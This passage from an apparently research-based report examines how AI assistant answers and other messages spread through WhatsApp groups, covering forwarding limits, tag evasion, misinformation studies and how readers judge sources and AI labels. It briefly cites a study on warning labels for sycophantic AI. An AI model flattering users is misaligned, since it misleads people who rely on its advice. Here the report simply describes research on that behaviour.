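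All these figures come from public political groups during election campaigns, where members are mostly strangers and many are activists who want messages to spread. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that such groups form a "backbone" from which misinformation can reach the rest of WhatsApp. That is plausible for political rumours, but less so for an assistant's advice on back pain, which is more likely to start in a family group whose members share few other groups. The values of α and β are also assumed, and nobody has estimated them for chatbot answers.

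### When a forward dies out

A simpler calculation shows how a limit could stop a message. Suppose that everyone who forwards a message does so once and then loses interest. The average number of new forwarders that each forwarder produces is

R = p × f × (m − 1)

where p is the share of readers who forward the message, f is the number of groups each forwarder sends it to, and m is the number of people in a group. One is subtracted from m because the sender is also a member. If R is above 1, each round of forwarding tends to be larger than the last. If R is below 1, the message dies out.

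For example, suppose each group has 101 members and one reader in 500 forwards the message, so that p = 0.002. If each forwarder sends it to five groups, R = 0.002 × 5 × 100 = 1, so each forwarder leads to one more on average. Each round then reaches an average of 500 readers, for a total of 5,000 after ten rounds. If each forwarder can send it to only one group, R falls to 0.2. The message is then forwarded an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times, including the first forward, and reaches about 125 readers.

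The current rules combine the two cases, because a fresh message can go to five groups but a forward can go to only one. The first sender reaches 500 readers, one of them forwards the message, and that forward leads to about 125 more readers before the chain ends. Of the roughly 625 total readers, 80% received the message directly from the first sender.

The next table shows the average number of readers per forwarder when R is exactly 1. If a larger share of readers forward a message, its spread can keep growing.

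| Groups per forwarder | Groups of 101 | Groups of 256 | Groups of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 in 25,600 | 1 in 65,280 | 1 in 261,888 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 20,460 |
| 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,275 | 1 in 5,115 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 255 | 1 in 1,023 |

Under the old limit of 256, almost any message could have spread if people had used the full limit. A limit of one group stops messages that few readers want to forward, but even in groups of 101 it doesn't stop a message alarming enough for 2% of readers to pass on. The lower limit therefore filters messages by how much people want to share them, and the earlier sections give no reason to expect an assistant's most shareable answers to be its most accurate.

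The formula ignores overlap between groups, so it counts a person who belongs to three of them three times. It also leaves out forwards to individuals. In the formula, f is the number of groups people actually choose, which may be far below the limit. If forwarders under a limit of five send a message to an average of 1.5 groups, cutting the limit to one lowers R from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example, but the message would have died out even without the cut.

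Some readers are more likely to forward than others. *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida, 2021) found that the ten most active spreaders in 155 public political groups accounted for between 8% and 26% of all the misinformation shared in a week during Brazil's 2018 election. Such people may belong to many groups and be willing to forward repeatedly. An average value of p doesn't show these differences, and a message that dies out in most families may spread widely once it reaches one of these people.

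Real counts suggest that most forwards do die out. For Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, about 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated messages from 5,953 groups, most of them private. The median group had 104 members, close to the 101 in the example. The messages date from October 2023 to June 2024, after the one-group rule arrived. The researchers counted how many had each number on the forwarding counter:

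| Forwarding counter | Messages |
|---|---|
| 0 (not a forward) | 3,629,277 |
| 1 | 803,607 |
| 2 | 179,204 |
| 3 | 70,262 |
| 4 | 34,192 |
| 5 or more | 74,037 |

In the simple model, R is estimated by dividing the number of copies at one step by the number at the step before. The ratio is 0.22 from step one to step two, 0.39 from two to three, and 0.49 from three to four, all well below 1. It probably rises because dull messages drop out early, leaving the ones that people like to share. These estimates are rough because the counter misses anything that people copied by hand, but they are consistent with most forwards stopping after one step.

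An estimate by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They used the times at which the same content appeared in different groups to estimate that each group passed it on to between 2.9 and 3.8 others, depending on the type of content. However, they had to exclude content that appeared in only one of their groups, which removes most of the messages that didn't spread, so their estimate describes the minority that did.

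The estimate may also reflect sharing other than forwarding. For content with a counter of zero, it is 2.79 groups, almost the same as the 2.92 for content with a counter of three. People may have reposted this content without the forward button, or posted the same greeting card independently. The method may also distinguish poorly between kinds of spread. To reconstruct the missing parts of each chain, the researchers had to assume they had seen about 2% of the groups involved.

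### The reductions WhatsApp reported

In its April 2020 announcement, WhatsApp wrote that total forwards had fallen by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. Later that month, a WhatsApp spokesperson said that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70% since the one-chat limit, according to BGR's *WhatsApp says sharing limits help stop the spread of fake news* (2020).

If everyone had been sending each message to 20 chats before the limit, a limit of five would have cut forwards by 75% even if the number of forwarders had stayed the same. The first figure, a fall of 25%, suggests that most people were already choosing only a few chats, or that they got round the limit by forwarding repeatedly. Either way, the fivefold or fiftyfold reductions in the tables above are upper bounds on a limit's effect in practice.

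The 70% fall is the best evidence that a limit of one chat changes how people forward messages. But it covers less than three weeks, and no comparison group kept the old limit. WhatsApp had also reported a significant increase in forwarding just before the change, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal as the first shock of the pandemic passed.

Both figures count forwards, so they do not show how many people read the messages, whether false messages fell more than true ones, or whether people switched to copying text instead. WhatsApp also did not explain how it counts highly forwarded messages when the counter is inside an encrypted message. One guess is that the app on each phone reports totals without revealing any content.

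Content can spread quickly even when forwards are limited. In 2019, Brazil's education minister defended cuts to university budgets by claiming that campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. The circulation of old and out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours, Poynter reported, although the forwarding limit of five was already in force.

### Saving and resending

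In July 2018, less than two weeks after the forwarding tag appeared, fact-checkers in Brazil saw people saving pictures and sending them as new ones to remove the tag, according to a Poynter report from that month.

Saving a picture and sending it again also gets round the forwarding limit. Melo explains that a forwarded message points to the same encrypted file on WhatsApp's server, and the chain continues. When someone resends a saved picture, the phone uploads a new encrypted file and the counter starts from zero. To WhatsApp, the two files look unrelated, because encrypting the same picture twice gives different data. Copying and pasting a text also resets its counter.

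To see how often tags go missing, Melo looked at messages from the members' side, where the pictures are readable, and used software to match identical ones. In public political groups during Brazil's 2022 election campaign, 136,924 pictures, videos, recordings and documents had the "Forwarded many times" tag on at least one copy. People shared them 1,037,113 times, and 612,855 of those copies (59%) did not have the tag. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, gives the same percentage and covers about 10 million messages from 1,101 groups.

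The 59% includes copies that lack the tag because they passed through fewer than five chats, as well as copies where people evaded it, and the study cannot completely separate the two. The most popular items give clearer evidence. Among those with more than 100 shares, 14% did not have the tag on any copy, and only 31% had it on more than half. Voice recordings kept the tag most often and pictures were among the least likely to keep it, as one would expect if saving and resending is the main cause, since most people know how to save a picture.

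A screenshot of an assistant's answer also starts with a counter of zero, so it can be forwarded from the first group to five groups, even if it shows a message that already had the "Forwarded many times" tag. The ibuprofen answer in the previous section passed through five chats, but only the cousin used the forward button. Her forward had a counter of one, and the later copies, screenshot and retyped sentence all went back to zero. The people at work saw no forwarded tag, so they did not get even the modest hint it gives some readers about where a message came from.

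The limits might make such losses more common. If someone wants to send a tagged answer to four groups and the app allows only one at a time, they might copy the text or take a screenshot instead, and both make it easy to leave out a caveat. No study has checked whether people do this with chatbot answers.

Assistants also create a kind of spread that forwarding limits were never meant to address. A rumour usually needs a chain of people to reach thousands of groups, but an assistant can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people separately. If 10,000 people receive that answer and 2% of them each post it in one group of 101 members, it reaches 20,000 other people in 200 groups, again ignoring overlap. None of these posts is a forward, so every forward counter stays at zero and even a limit of one chat would not have prevented any of them.

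## What circulates about health and politics, and its effect on beliefs

Among messages donated from private WhatsApp groups in three countries, between a tenth and a third of the most heavily forwarded were misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not the sharer knows it is). But messages forwarded that heavily are only about 1% of the total, and experiments that reduced people's exposure to misinformation before elections did not make their beliefs more accurate on average. This research covers forwarded messages in general, so the findings apply to chatbot answers only where the two are alike.

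### How researchers see into closed groups

Encryption prevents both researchers and the company that runs the app from reading a chat, so researchers have to join the group or get help from a member. Joining is easy when a group advertises its invitation link. For *Images and misinformation in political groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for links to groups about Indian politics. They joined more than 5,000 groups and saved over 5 million messages from 250,000 people between October 2018 and June 2019.

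This method captures every message in a group, but groups that recruit strangers are unusual. Daniels wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, an old company statement, that over 90% of WhatsApp messages in Brazil went from one person to another and that most groups had about six members. A collection of public groups also over-represents whoever advertises most. About 24% of the Indian groups belonged to the governing party, the BJP, or to religious groups that loosely supported it, and only 5% to Congress, the main opposition party.

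Researchers can study private groups through data donation, using tools such as WhatsApp Explorer. The tool removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces, but people who agree to donate may not receive the same messages as people who refuse. To protect privacy, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, also left out groups with fewer than six members, including many of the small groups that Daniels described. Their data would not include an assistant's answer about a father's pills that a woman pasted into a chat with her two brothers.

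Diary studies can cover even the smallest chats, because participants report each day what they received and forwarded. But the researchers never see the messages, so they cannot check whether the content was true. Other researchers ask volunteers to send in messages that look false. This gives them the actual messages, but misses any false ones that the volunteers believed.

None of these methods reliably identifies a chatbot answer. A donated message contains the text but not where the sender got it, and a person keeping a diary may not know the source either.

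### Misinformation in public and private groups

Garimella and Eckles studied images, which made up 35% of the messages in the public groups in their study. Three journalists labelled 2,500 of them, a random 500 and the 2,000 most-shared. After weighting the two samples, the researchers estimated that about 13% of all image shares were misinformation. The journalists could not judge another 42% without a longer investigation, so the true figure may be considerably higher.

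The most-shared pictures were misinformation about twice as often as the random ones (26% compared with 13%). This fits the idea, raised in an earlier section about chatbot answers, that people forward wrong content more readily, but these were political pictures in an election season. Around a third of the false pictures were real old photographs with a new and misleading description. An old screenshot of an assistant's answer could mislead in the same way, for example if it names a polling date or a vaccine rule that has since changed.

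Garimella and colleagues collected only the messages in private groups that were tagged "Forwarded many times". Local fact-checkers and researchers labelled them, with the surrounding messages in view.

| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 men from one village | 74 university students | 75 adults from a list of research volunteers |
| Period | June–August 2023 | March–July 2024 | February–August 2024 |
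| Private groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Tagged messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Share that was misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Share that was political propaganda | 18.6% | 3.9% | 23.8% |

The subjects of the misinformation differed by country. In India, 44% of it was anti-Muslim. In Colombia, 45% was political and 17% was about health. Health was a leading theme in Indonesia, where 16 of the 28 viral health messages were false. One recommended raw papaya juice as an instant cure for dengue fever, and another onions for poisonous snake bites.

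The samples are small and far from representative. All the Indian donors were Hindu, although many Muslims live in the village, and the Colombian list may over-represent educated and left-leaning people. The differences between the columns could therefore be due as much to who took part as to the countries themselves.

These percentages also describe only the most viral messages. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella (2026) analyzed 5.5 million messages that 3,127 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated around the 2024 election. About 1% had the "Forwarded many times" tag. If 26% of tagged messages were false there too, viral misinformation would make up roughly one message in 400. A person whose groups produce 200 messages a day would see one about every two days. This estimate excludes false messages without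 the tag.

Nemani and Garimella used AI models to sort a sample of the messages by subject. Commerce was the largest category at 24%, followed by politics at 16%, although only about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political. Health accounted for 4.5%. Political messages were about twice as likely as the average message to have the viral tag, while health messages were close to the average.

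The format made a larger difference. Among health messages, 8.9% of videos had the tag, compared with 1.2% of images and 0.75% of texts. People usually share an assistant's answer as text or a screenshot, so it may be less likely than a video to travel through a long chain of forwards. But copying resets the forwarding counter, so the tag undercounts the spread of text and screenshots.

The researchers also tested whether AI models could find misleading messages automatically. They scored the models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the relevant messages and raises few false alarms. The score was 0.67 for political content but only 0.26 for misleading claims. A statistical correction for the rarity of misleading claims raised the second score to 0.54. Newer models would probably do better, since the text model was small and is now old. But the human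 annotators often disagreed with each other, which limits how well anyone can measure a model against them.

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University worked on all three of these studies, and two cover only India. Similar results across them are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from independent teams in different places.

### Who passes on health messages, and what they contain

*Tracking Private WhatsApp Discourse About COVID-19 in Singapore* (Tan, Wee and colleagues, 2021) reports a diary study from the first months of the pandemic. Over one week, 151 adults completed 924 of a possible 1,057 evening reports on the COVID-19 messages they had received, forwarded or discussed that day.

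About half the participants forwarded at least one COVID-19 message during the week, and 78% received at least one forward in a one-to-one chat. Software grouped people with similar habits. Twenty-one participants, about one in seven, both received and passed on many forwards. Another 47 received many but rarely passed them on. The other 83 saw few forwards, though 46 of them often discussed the pandemic in their own words.

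The sample was small, so the one-in-seven figure could easily be anything from about 9% to 20%, even if the volunteers were typical of Singapore. Most were highly educated, so they may not have been typical. Tan and colleagues treated forwarding as a rough sign of risky content, but the diary counted COVID-19 messages of every kind, and someone who forwarded ten a day may have been sending health ministry notices. The study shows that a minority did much of the forwarding, but it does not identify who spread false claims.

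That concentration probably applies to chatbot answers too, because a relative who forwards everything is unlikely to leave them out. Participants forwarded an average of 5.3 messages a week to individuals and 2.7 to groups. Studies of donated group messages miss the forwards to individuals.

*COVID-19–Associated Misinformation Across the South Asian Diaspora* (Sharma, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) examines the content of false health messages. The team asked South Asians around the world to send in WhatsApp messages that they thought contained misinformation or rumours, and received 108 between March and June 2021. They analysed the 55 that remained after removing duplicates, messages in other languages, and those that were accurate or off topic. Because volunteers chose messages that looked false to them, the collection cannot show how common misinformation was.

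Some messages containing false health advice were wrong throughout, such as one that falsely carried Unicef's name and claimed that the coronavirus dies at 26–27 °C, so people should drink hot water and get more sun. Others mixed good advice with bad. One recommended masks and keeping a distance, both supported by evidence, along with eating vegetarian food and taking off belts and rings. A third of the messages included pleas to forward them.

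Messages that mix true and false claims resemble chatbot errors more than wholly false messages do. An assistant seldom invents an entire cure, but it may give six correct sentences about a medicine and one wrong dose. A reader who recognises the correct parts has some reason to trust the rest. Pleas to forward a message are less relevant because assistants do not normally add them, although the person who posts an answer can.

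### How much of it is AI-generated

The first counts of AI-generated content on WhatsApp come from Uttar Pradesh in 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. For Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, about 400 people in three villages donated messages from over 1,000 groups. Of roughly 2,000 items that went viral between August and October 2023, fewer than a dozen were recognisably AI-generated. These were mostly images and videos, including pictures of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as a real one in Ayodhya.

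The study found no AI-written text. Garimella suggests that either AI tools for Hindi were still immature or the annotators could not tell AI text from human text. If the annotators could not tell, the count of zero would be meaningless as an estimate of how much there was.

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, measured how common AI-generated images were during the 2024 Indian election. They had 2.1 million images from 3,547 donors and checked a random tenth. One AI model picked out suspicious images, a second model reviewed them, and people examined the 3,158 that remained. They found that 0.7% of the images were AI-generated. The researchers then tested how many such images the first model missed and raised their estimate to 1.1%. The first model caught 98% of pictures from one image generator but only 49% from another that made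 more realistic ones.

Two-thirds of the AI images were greetings, devotional pictures and similar social content. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, and AI images were less likely than others to have the "Forwarded many times" tag. These results are evidence that fake pictures did not flood that election. The study did not examine text, so its results have little bearing on people who ask an assistant about a rash and paste the reply.

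More recent measurements come mainly from public platforms:

- *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified about 12% of images in election-related posts on X as AI-generated, but only about 1% of texts.
- *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites estimates of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles.
- *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found growing use of AI by candidates, who often did not disclose it. It counts only what detection tools can recognise.
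- Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that false AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking organisation checks.

The AI-generated share of posts is 1% on X and 40% on Medium and Quora, so none of these figures is a safe guess for WhatsApp. The messages people send their families are also shorter than the articles they write for Medium. Full Fact's share depends on which claims its staff choose to check, and it covers only false content, so it leaves out accurate chatbot answers that people paste into groups.

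No published measurement of AI-written text in encrypted groups appears to exist for 2025 or 2026, and one would be hard to make. Suppose that 1% of messages are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of human messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 80 of the 100 AI-written ones and 198 of the 9,900 human ones, so 71% of its flags would be wrong.

Researchers can correct the total if they know the detector's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can distort the result. For example, if the true share is 1% and researchers assume the detector flags 2% of human messages when it actually flags 2.5%, their corrected estimate is 1.6%. Error rates measured on long English essays are a poor guide to those for three-line messages in Hindi, especially when the sender has cut or reworded the assistant's text. A copied sentence may also have no distinguishing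 features, unlike a forwarded picture, which keeps the image generator's visible flaws.

### Experiments that reduced exposure

If misinformation on WhatsApp strongly shapes beliefs, people who see less of it should end up better informed. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, tested this with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They told a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio for three weeks and not to open such files by hand, and they monitored whether the group complied. A few days after the election, all participants answered questions about rumours and true news stories from the campaign.

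The group without media recalled fewer false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in that group recalled fewer rumours than about 65% of the comparison group. The group also recalled less true news, but by a smaller amount. They were no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and their political polarisation and well-being did not change.

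The average combined opposite effects. People who had previously received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while people who had rarely received it became worse. This may be because the first group lost mostly repetitive rumours, while the second lost some of the little news that reached them.

The team tested the idea again in India, South Africa and Brazil before elections in 2024. Ventura (2025) reports results for 2,220 people in the seminar slides *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*. For four weeks, some avoided media on WhatsApp and others limited their total time on the app. The limit was five minutes a day according to the slides, but ten according to the abstract of the preprint with the same title.

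Participants then saw four true and four false headlines and said which they had seen before and which they believed. Those who had cut their use had seen less misinformation and less news. They were no more accurate and no less polarised than the others, but they reported feeling better.

Several things could explain why less exposure did not lead to more accurate beliefs. Many people already disbelieve the rumours they see, and others receive rumours that match what they already think. The same claims also reach people through television, friends and other apps. Three or four weeks may be too short to change views formed over years. Seeing less true news can also cancel the benefit of seeing less false news.

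The effect could also be real but too small to detect. Suppose that turning off media lowered the share of people who saw a rumour from 50% to 35%, and that seeing it convinced one person in ten. Belief would then fall by 1.5 percentage points, or 1.5 million people in a country of 100 million voters. With 350 people in each group and about 20% believing the rumour, the margin of error for the difference is about six points. Asking about several rumours narrows the margin, but a study of this size could still miss an effect of one or two points.

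How far these results apply to chatbot answers depends on the answers' form and subject. Turning off media hides screenshots but not pasted text, so only the time limit in the second experiment reduced exposure to both. Both experiments also asked about political news, on which many voters have firm opinions. A person who reads a forwarded answer about how long to wait between two medicines may have no prior opinion and could be easier to persuade, but the experiments provide no evidence either way.

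*Don't Talk to Strangers*, which surveyed a representative panel of Brazilian internet users twice, found that people in WhatsApp groups with strangers tended to become more misinformed about COVID-19 over time. Using WhatsApp for news generally had no such association, except among supporters of President Bolsonaro. The survey does not show that the groups caused the change, because people already inclined to believe rumours may have been more likely to join groups with strangers.

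### True, partly true and false messages

*How Shades of Truth and Age Affect Responses to COVID-19 (Mis)Information* (Vijaykumar, Jin and Pagliari, 2021) reports an experiment that varied how accurate a message was, whereas Ventura and colleagues varied how much people saw. In May and June 2020, 725 WhatsApp users in the UK and 729 in Brazil were randomly assigned to read a false, partly false or true version of an imitation WhatsApp forward about garlic and COVID-19. Every version named the World Health Organization (WHO) as its source and asked the reader to share it.

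Participants then rated the statement that garlic could cure them of COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Belief was low on average, at 2.16 in the UK and 1.96 in Brazil. In the UK, belief did not differ significantly between the three messages. In Brazil, people who had read the true message believed in the garlic cure more than those who had read the false one. Mentioning garlic and COVID-19 together might have made the idea more familiar, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

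In the UK, readers found the true message more credible than the partly false or wholly false one. In Brazil, they found the wholly false message less credible than the other two. Readers in both countries were more willing to share the true message than the wholly false one. These are survey answers, and people may be less careful with a real message from a relative.

Younger adults believed the garlic claim more than people aged 55 and over did, and were more willing to share the messages. Everyone then saw a genuine WHO graphic that rejected the claim. They rated it more credible than the first message, but average belief in the cure hardly changed, and it rose slightly among older adults in the UK.

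Because every participant read some message about garlic, the experiment cannot show whether reading a false one raises belief compared with reading nothing. It offers limited evidence that people may read an accurate chatbot answer without coming away with an accurate belief. The Brazilian result for the partly false message also suggests that readers may not discount an answer that contains an error among correct statements. But the messages were short, named a famous authority and concerned a cure that many people already doubted, so the size of these effects could be quite different for an assistant's answer.

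### Why rare health errors still matter

Average beliefs are a poor measure of danger when the harm falls on a few people. Sharma and colleagues cite research on false pandemic remedies, including concentrated alcohol, hand sanitizer and the seeds of the poisonous plant Datura, that led to illness, blindness and deaths. Most people who saw such advice presumably ignored it, so a survey of everyone who saw it might have found almost no change in average belief.

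A wrong dose can harm a single reader who follows it, while a false political claim usually has to sway many voters to change an election. In rare cases, political rumours can also have terrible effects, such as the mob killings in India.

The ibuprofen message described earlier, which lost its warning about kidney disease as people copied it, shows how a small risk can add up across many readers. If 100,000 people read it, 1% of them have a condition that makes the drug dangerous for them, and 5% of those act on the advice and come to harm, then 50 people are harmed. The calculation is the same whether an assistant or a neighbour wrote the message, so evidence from ordinary forwards applies well here. In an experiment with 700 readers, only seven would be expected to have the condition, and there would be about a 70% chance that none of the 700 came to harm.

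## How readers judge the source of a forwarded answer

The people who read "ibuprofen is fine for back pain" in their work group could not tell that the advice came from an AI assistant. Readers judge a message partly by who they think it came from. In experiments, a trusted news brand makes true and false messages more believable by similar amounts, while an AI label tends to make news slightly less believable. None of these experiments used a chatbot answer forwarded in a private chat, so applying their results to one takes some inference.

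### Four sources a reader might credit

Attribution is the information in a message about who or what produced it and which sources it rests on. When an assistant's answer reaches a group chat, a later reader might credit any of these:

- The sender. Pasted text with no attribution looks like the sender's own words, so a man who trusts his sister may extend that trust to text she never checked.
- The assistant, if the message names it or the screenshot shows its logo.
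- The sources the assistant cites. "According to the World Health Organization" puts the WHO's reputation behind the sentence, even if the WHO never published anything of the kind.
- Nobody. The reader treats the message as something that is going round, and falls back on whether it sounds right.

Source misattribution means presenting a claim as coming from a source that did not make it. It doesn't have to begin with a lie. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes a video that spread on WhatsApp in 2018 and appeared to show the BBC reporting the start of a nuclear war. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster, and the original carried a notice that it was fiction. The copies that went viral lacked the notice but still had the BBC logo.

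### False messages with the BBC's name

Vaccari and colleagues tested how a trusted name on a WhatsApp message affects readers. In May and June 2023, they showed 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK a realistic picture of a chat in which someone had written "Came across this just now. Worth thinking about." above a short news item about climate change or voter identification. The researchers randomly varied whether the item was true or false, and whether it had no source or had the BBC News logo and a link to the BBC's website. The false items came from misinformation circulating at the time, and the true ones from fact-checkers' corrections.

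Participants then rated, from 0 to 4, how credible the message was and how likely they were to share it, stay silent, ask the sender for more information, offer information themselves, or check it online. The table gives the averages for three of these six ratings.

| Message | Credibility | Would share it | Would ask for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, BBC News | 2.01 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
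| False, BBC News | 1.89 | 0.87 | 1.61 |
| True, no source | 1.84 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| False, no source | 1.65 | 0.73 | 1.78 |

Across true and false messages together, the BBC's name raised credibility by 0.2 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. It lowered people's willingness to ask for more information by 0.24 points and raised their willingness to stay silent by 0.15. The increase in sharing was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The name had no clear effect on whether people would check the message online.

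People rated true messages 0.16 points more credible than false ones, a slightly smaller difference than the BBC's name made. They therefore found a false message with the BBC's name about as credible as a true message with no name. The difference between the name's effect on false messages and on true ones was well within the range of chance, although the researchers had expected the name to help false messages more.

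They describe responses to false BBC messages as statistically indistinguishable from responses to true ones, but readers may have noticed some difference. The true BBC messages scored 0.125 points higher for credibility, and by a rough calculation from the published margins of error, that gap is on the border of statistical significance. The effects are small throughout, with the BBC's name explaining 1% or less of the variation in any answer. Participants were imagining how they would act, and the BBC is unusually well trusted in Britain.

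The experiment concerns news messages in general, but its result probably also applies to an assistant's answer that cites the BBC or a health service, because readers respond to the name they see, however it got there. The experiment also varied whether the imagined sender was a relative, a friend or an acquaintance, and this did not change the effect of the BBC's name. The name therefore seems to make a difference even when someone close to the reader sends the message.

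### What people think the forwarded tag means

WhatsApp's forwarded tag indicates that the sender did not write the message, but it gives no names. It is the only information about origin that the app adds by itself. Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022) studied the tag's effect in Singapore with an experiment and then interviews in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?*.

In the experiment, 266 people each rated the credibility of two WhatsApp messages, one with the tag and one without, on a scale from 1 to 7. The messages were about homosexuality, a divisive subject where the study took place. The average rating was 3.27 with the tag and 3.47 without it. The published test statistic and p-value do not match, though either would pass the usual threshold for significance. Agreement with the message could matter more than the tag. Participants with favourable attitudes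 to gay people rated the supportive messages 0.54 points higher than the hostile ones.

The researchers then talked to 64 WhatsApp users, 18 individually and 46 in groups. Some said the tag made them more careful, as WhatsApp intended. Others took it as a good sign. One participant said the two arrows that mark a message forwarded many times meant it was "more reliable". Another trusted forwarded instructions from a professor because the person passing them on could not have edited them. Some older users were pleased that somebody had thought of them.

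Both results can be right, because trust can fall by 0.2 points on average even if some people trust a tagged message more. But they make it hard to predict how the tag will affect any particular group.

Readers are right that forwarding leaves a message unaltered, but the tag doesn't show whether someone changed the text before it was first forwarded. If a neighbour pastes half of an assistant's answer into a chat and a friend forwards it, the next reader receives an exact copy of that half. Some interviewees also thought that forwarding showed less effort and sincerity than copying and pasting. On that view, a pasted answer benefits from having no tag and from looking as if the sender took some trouble over it.

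In Britain, few people read the tags as a warning. The Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people, which a Loughborough University team designed using findings from interviews with 102 people. Only about 10% of those surveyed understood the tags as the team believes Meta intended, as a prompt to reconsider a message whose original source is unknown. About half could not remember seeing the tags, did not know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misreading was that they marked viral entertainment such as jokes, and around 10% thought they indicated accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content.

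The 10% figure may slightly understate how well the public understands the tags. Respondents had to say what the tags indicate that a message "potentially contains", but the tag describes how the message travelled, so someone who took "Forwarded" literally might have struggled to answer. Even so, a label that half the public cannot interpret is a weak defence, and it would not show even those who understand it that an assistant wrote the message.

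### When the label names an AI

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) measured how naming an assistant affected readers, using a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, it ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

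The ChatGPT label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. This drop is similar in size to the gain from the BBC's name in the WhatsApp experiment, although the two studies asked different questions. Readers also became less interested in the policy, but their support for it and their general concern about misinformation did not change. Some of the drop in perceived accuracy may have come from readers learning that a BBC journalist had not written what looked like a BBC article. A pasted answer in a family chat does not start with a BBC article's credibility, so a label could not lower its perceived accuracy in this way.

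The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Of those people, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about the technology, or were unsure. Most people know far more about it now, so the penalty may have shrunk since 2024.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews a study in which an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, regardless of whether the headlines were true or who had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had checked the text. In another study in the review, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. Like the BBC's name, an AI label on news affects belief in true and false claims alike, so it does little to help readers tell them apart.

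Labels may matter less for advice than for news. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of advisory paragraphs with various AI disclaimers, trust was generally high whichever disclaimer people saw, averaging 3.94 out of 5. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people and found no detectable difference between a plain AI disclosure and no label. Warnings that the AI was sycophantic made people trust it a little less but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. People in that study were evaluating an AI system, so it is only indirect evidence about how people respond to AI advice forwarded by a relative.

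How readers interpret a label also depends on the messages around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises two findings. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after being told the labelling policy. And when researchers labelled the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either people or AI, the AI label reduced trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. A group chat is such a mixture. If only some of the members who paste an assistant's answers mention the assistant, readers may find the unmarked answers more credible.

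Senders may also have a reason not to mention the assistant. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust in a news outlet as well as in the article. Readers might likewise trust a relative who writes "ChatGPT told me this" less than one who pastes the answer as her own, even though the first is more honest.

Some people, however, give considerable weight to an assistant's word. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) showed participants headlines with verdicts attributed to ChatGPT, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Participants' ratings followed the verdicts closely. The reported statistics imply that the verdict accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived accuracy, compared with 1% or less for the BBC's name on WhatsApp. Political loyalty affected the response, and ratings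 fell sharply when ChatGPT judged a headline from the reader's own side inaccurate.

These verdicts gave readers an opinion about the headline as well as a source's name, so the same verdict from a stranger might also have influenced them. Still, the comparison suggests that "ChatGPT wrote this" and "ChatGPT checked this" are very different messages. A screenshot of an assistant confirming a rumour is closer to the second message.

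In a National Taiwan University survey reported by the Taipei Times, most of the frequent users of generative AI said they trusted machine-generated information more than information from people, although 80% of respondents had spotted errors in AI content. In a group that includes both enthusiasts and sceptics, an AI label could raise one member's confidence and lower another's, which is another reason for caution about averages.

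### Faked and staged screenshots

An assistant's name can also appear on words it never produced. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, or ask an image generator for a picture of a chat. They can also tell the assistant to repeat a sentence, then crop out the instruction. This is harder to disprove because the assistant did produce the words.

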